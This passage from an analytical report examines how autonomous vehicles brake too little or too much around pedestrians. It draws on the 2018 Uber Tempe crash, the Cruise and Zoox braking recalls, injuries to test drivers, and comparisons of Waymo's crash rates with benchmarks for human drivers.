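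If developers adjust a controller each time it fails against the reserve model, they gradually tune it to that model as well. For this reason, Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid entrants to train on their test scenes. A developer working alone needs a similar rule, such as using the reserve model only to approve or reject a finished version.

### Putting people in the loop

Tests with real people are the only ones that don't depend on a pedestrian model. They are particularly good at detecting over-caution, because unnecessary braking shows up quickly when people behave normally. To tell a 17% hard-braking rate from a 38% one, a virtual-reality study would need about 70 crossings per controller, or somewhat more if each person crosses several times. Several of the gap-acceptance experiments described earlier were larger.

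Tests with human volunteers are much less useful for rare dangers. Volunteers in a headset seldom run out after a ball, and at a crosswalk in Virginia they needed longer gaps in virtual reality than on the street, which would make a controller look safer than it is. Simulated pedestrians are still needed to test dashes and falls. Developers can adjust the simulation to match how the volunteers crossed, then tune the controller again.

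One round of tuning may not be enough, because people also adapt to the car. COMMOTIONS pedestrians respond to the car during an encounter but don't learn from one encounter to the next. The September model does learn, and further training among slower cars that usually gave way made it walk straight across more often. Real pedestrians may also do this more often once they know that a fleet stops for them. A braking distance tuned to their habits before the cars arrived could then be wrong for the same street a year later. Testing for this would mean bringing the same volunteers back over days or weeks, retuning the controller after their behaviour changes, and repeating until neither their behaviour nor the controller's setting changes much.

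## What have vehicles on public roads shown about braking too little and too much?

Simulations can't show how often vehicles brake too little or too much on real streets, or who gets hurt. On public roads, a person has died after a vehicle braked late, sudden braking has led to several recalls and injuries, and one company's vehicles have driven enough driverless miles to be compared with human drivers.

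### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, but an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, so it was not strictly an autonomous vehicle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's records.

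| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | Path it predicted | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | None | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Stationary | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately unknown and a vehicle | Stationary, or along the next lane | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Kept going |
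| 1.5 | An unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software's design did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. The software also discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her classification. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the next lane.

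Uber's car didn't brake hard even when it recognised the danger. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. If braking within those limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber told investigators that it held back braking because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

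When the car's radar first detected the woman, about 107 m away, the car could have stopped just in time by braking gently, at 2 m/s², after a half-second reaction. By the time the software recognised an emergency, the car was about 22 m away and needed to brake at 8.4 m/s². Police estimated that it could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, but the software's limits did not allow it to brake that hard.

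The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also weakened the braking, because at that rate braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. If it had also had the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. By the formula Ramesh and colleagues use, that would have cut the chance of serious injury from 86% to 45%.

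Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph.

Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed sudden braking. But the software had no cautious response to an object it couldn't identify. Slowing from 44 to 30 mph and speeding up again would have delayed the car by about a second if the alarm had been false.

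The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly and not supervising its operators well enough. A few months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

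Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it used two operators per car, a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. The new software accounted for people crossing anywhere, remembered their earlier positions and no longer held back emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. An emergency stop from that speed takes only about 13 m, so the software had longer to check for false alarms before it had to brake.

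### Recalls for sudden braking

US regulators have since investigated two companies for the opposite error, braking too much. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the investigation, lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist).

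Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) says that a car could brake unexpectedly if it mispredicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, if its sensors lost precision at close range, or if it reacted wrongly to something ahead. So the car sometimes braked because someone was close behind, which made a collision more likely. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

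These figures allow a rough check on the earlier invented example, in which a hard stop had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $50,000 rear-end collision. Four injuries in 7,632 events is about 1 in 1,900, although with so few injuries the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 750 to 1 in 7,000. If the rate is 1 in 1,900 and each injury costs $50,000, a hard stop costs about $26 on average. It is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h by at least 1 in 18,000.

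This could reverse the earlier judgement on the car that Wang, Dogar and colleagues tuned against a hostile jaywalker. With the invented risk, the extra hard braking was worthwhile if more than about one person in 430,000 dashed out. The Cruise figure raises that threshold to about one in 8,400, so the car that brakes less would be the better choice if one person in 50,000 dashes out.

The Cruise figure probably overstates the risk of braking for a pedestrian, since some of the cars braked when someone was close behind. It also depends on the thresholds for hard braking, which NHTSA doesn't give. NHTSA counted every event that met them, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Still, the comparison shows how much the choice of controller depends on a number that companies could measure but rarely publish.

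Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. It describes two crashes in April 2024, both in test cars with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle trying to overtake hit the car from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcycle came up quickly between lanes, and the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), the cyclist problem occurred when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk.

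NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to Zoox's hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox argued the problem was too rare and too minor to count as a defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025, after updating the software. It said the two problems had not recurred after April 2024 and had never occurred on its driverless test robotaxis.

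Hard braking thus injured some of the same kinds of people it is meant to protect. One fleet can also brake both too much and too little. When NHTSA closed its investigation into Cruise's braking, it was still looking into reports that Cruise cars had encroached on pedestrians, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. Moving the braking threshold can't fix both errors, so a fleet with both needs better perception and prediction.

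### Injuries without a collision

Hard braking can also hurt people inside the car. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records that employers had filed with the US workplace-safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

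Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described their cars braking for road debris that didn't exist, and SlashGear reports that some drivers were still complaining of overly hard braking in July 2026.

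Some of the injuries probably came from necessary braking. SlashGear describes a Waymo that braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. If the children were in danger, braking hard was the right decision, even though it injured the driver. Braking earlier and more gently might have avoided both hitting the children and injuring the driver, but the reports don't give the children's distance from the car when it first detected them.

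Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators, and Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that injuries were few for the distance driven. Neither company gave an injury rate. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, expanded their testing, so part of the rise may reflect more miles driven. The records cover only employees, so they don't show how often paying passengers get hurt.

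### How often are AVs hit from behind?

If AVs brake more abruptly than people, other vehicles should run into them more often. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tested this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read 977 incident reports that AV companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

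In about 50 million miles, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. Waymo's rate was 40% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Waymos rear-ended the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

Waymo's own figures, through June 2026, cover over five times as many miles. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than the 169 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Injury crashes of all kinds were 82% fewer than expected. Front-to-rear crashes are the type in which Waymo improves least on human drivers, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes.

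Even the 48% reduction may come almost entirely from Waymos rarely hitting the car ahead. In a two-vehicle rear-end crash, one of the two cars is struck, so human drivers would be expected to be hit from behind in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Waymos were struck in the same share of their 88 crashes as in those Teoh and colleagues counted (13 of 15), they were struck in about 76. On this rough estimate, people behind a Waymo run into it and cause an injury only about 10% less often than they do behind a human driver.

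This doesn't prove that Waymos brake unnecessarily. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo was already stationary, and some drivers would have hit any car waiting at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But fault is a poor test for unnecessary braking, because people usually blame the driver behind even when the car in front had no reason to stop. Separating the causes would require data on each car's speed and braking in the seconds before impact, and on what it was braking for.

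### One step into a crosswalk

Late in 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested whether Waymos would yield at a marked crosswalk near home in San Francisco by taking one step off the kerb and stopping. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen Waymos drove past in a week. According to a summary by Best of AI, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025), the cars stopped only about 30% of the time.

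Waymo replied that its cars look for signs of intent, such as forward motion, and consider the speed and proximity of other vehicles. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* also quotes the company as saying that one of its cars might not stop if the cars next to it don't yield.

Fowler's pause makes the test harder to interpret. Someone who takes one step and stops looks much like someone who has decided to wait, so a controller that relies on the pedestrian's forward motion will tend to drive on. But careful pedestrians also step out and pause to check that the car is slowing. A controller that treats this pause as a decision to wait gives the car priority over the most careful pedestrians and conflicts with California's crosswalk law, which covers people who have paused as well as those still moving.

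Whether a car could have stopped also depends on how far away it was when Fowler stepped out, and the accounts of the test don't give distances. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* gives the road's speed limit as 35 mph. At that speed, a gentle stop takes about 69 m and an emergency stop about 23 m, so a car 20 m away could not have stopped in time. One pedestrian at one crosswalk is also a small sample. If 14 of 20 cars had failed to stop, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

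Waymo's point about adjacent cars is partly about safety. On a multi-lane road, a car that stops can lead a pedestrian to walk into the next lane, where another driver may not stop. Slowing down would still leave the car more options than driving past at full speed.

The test also shows a limit to applying the game of Chicken to present AVs. Pedestrians can exploit a car that always stops, but the cars in this test often didn't. If people in San Francisco learn from such encounters, they may conclude that they have to wait for a Waymo much as they do for a human driver.

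Waymo has since moved further in that direction by making its cars drive more assertively, the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025. A Waymo product manager called the change necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. It was meant to help the cars get through traffic, and nobody outside the company has measured its effect on pedestrians.

A small effect would not show up in crash rates. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers through March 2026, and Waymo's update through June gives the same percentage. The cars drove about 50 million miles between the two updates. At their average rate, they would have only one or two pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, so even a doubling would be hard to notice.

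A car that has stopped also has to determine when it is safe to move off. In October 2023, a human-driven vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her as it pulled over. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the one in Tempe did the most to shut down AV programmes. Zoox recalled its software in 2025 because, at speeds below 0.5 m/s, its vehicles might not detect someone lying right next to them, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*.

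### Pedestrian injuries per mile

Waymo is the only company with enough published mileage for a useful comparison with human drivers. Its cars covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, presumably including the one in Santa Monica. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. That is 93% fewer, or one such crash every 39 million miles instead of one every 2.9 million.

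Waymo's website gives no confidence interval for pedestrians. With 7 crashes, the long-run average number of crashes over the same distance could plausibly be from about 3 to 14. If the human estimate is exact, that range implies a reduction of 84% to 97%.

The human estimate is not exact, however, and depends on two adjustments. Waymo starts with police records from the same counties and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, and both raise the number of crashes expected from human drivers.

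Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment. They found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The human rate in their data is about 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million miles, a quarter of Waymo's benchmark. The table shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. The second and third rows apply other benchmarks to Waymo's 7 crashes.

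| Comparison | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 84% to 97% fewer |
| Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes | 7 | 63 | 89% fewer | 77% to 96% fewer |
| Human rate from Teoh and colleagues | 7 | 23 | 69% fewer | 37% to 88% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues' own comparison, 50 million miles | 1 | 4 | 76% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

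Waymo does better than human drivers in every row, and in the first three the difference is too large to be chance. The third row probably understates the improvement, because its human crash rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs with few pedestrians, while Waymo's cars spend much of their time in city centres. The fourth row is weak evidence on its own because it rests on a single crash. The evidence supports a large reduction in pedestrian injuries, though the size depends on the benchmark.

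The IIHS study is an independent check on how Waymo counts crashes, but it relies on mileage that Waymo supplied. Its method also involves more judgement. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 6 of the 39 incidents involving pedestrians, across all the companies, were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. Some filter is needed for a fair comparison, because the companies must report even very minor contact with a pedestrian and human drivers often don't.

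Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car safe. The same objection applies to Waymo's benchmark, which the company describes as the status quo. The British and UN standards instead use a careful and competent driver as the comparison, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they hit pedestrians. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) questions whether the public evidence yet shows that AVs are safer. That doubt is reasonable for deaths and for other companies, but hard to sustain for Waymo's injury crashes.

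Deaths are too rare to compare. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be expected to include fewer than one pedestrian death at the US average of one per 440 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Its results also come mostly from mapped city streets without snow and may not hold elsewhere.

### Other companies

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. Of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report, 50 involved Cruise vehicles and 10 involved Zoox vehicles. Two of the 41 driverless Cruise crashes involved pedestrians, compared with one of Waymo's 64. Without mileage, these counts can't show which company's cars were more dangerous to pedestrians.

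The news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on about 800,000 paid miles, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. Electrek says this is nearly four times the crash rate Tesla gives for human drivers. But the estimate rests on only about 14 crashes, some possibly minor. If only 22% were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, the rate of such crashes would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the 4.1 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. The police-reportable share may well be higher, since companies no longer had to report the most minor crashes after June 2025. The estimate does not show how often the robotaxis hit pedestrians, and human drivers would be unlikely to have hit even one in this many miles.

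### What crash rates leave out

Waymo counts a crash in these comparisons only if something touched its car. This leaves out a pedestrian who jumps back from a Waymo and falls, a driver behind who swerves to avoid it and hits someone else, and a rider who gets whiplash from a hard stop without a collision. The police records used for the human benchmark also leave out cars that weren't touched, so the comparison is consistent. But if AVs brake suddenly more often than people do, they will cause more of these uncounted injuries.

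The rates also don't measure the drawbacks of caution. Waymo's safety page doesn't report how often its cars brake hard, how much time they lose near pedestrians, or how long the drivers behind them wait. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* describes a video that Waymo released of a car stopping for a pedestrian who ran out from behind a parked car. A company has less reason to publish clips of unnecessary stops.

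Pedestrians' own caution can also make a fleet look safer. A crash rate doesn't distinguish between a car that yields and one that drives on because the person waits. This makes human drivers look safer too, since they often don't give way at crossings. Crash figures would miss the benefit to pedestrians if Waymos yield more often than human drivers, and the lost time and priority if they yield less often. The cars that drove past Fowler slightly lowered Waymo's crash rate, because they added miles without a crash.
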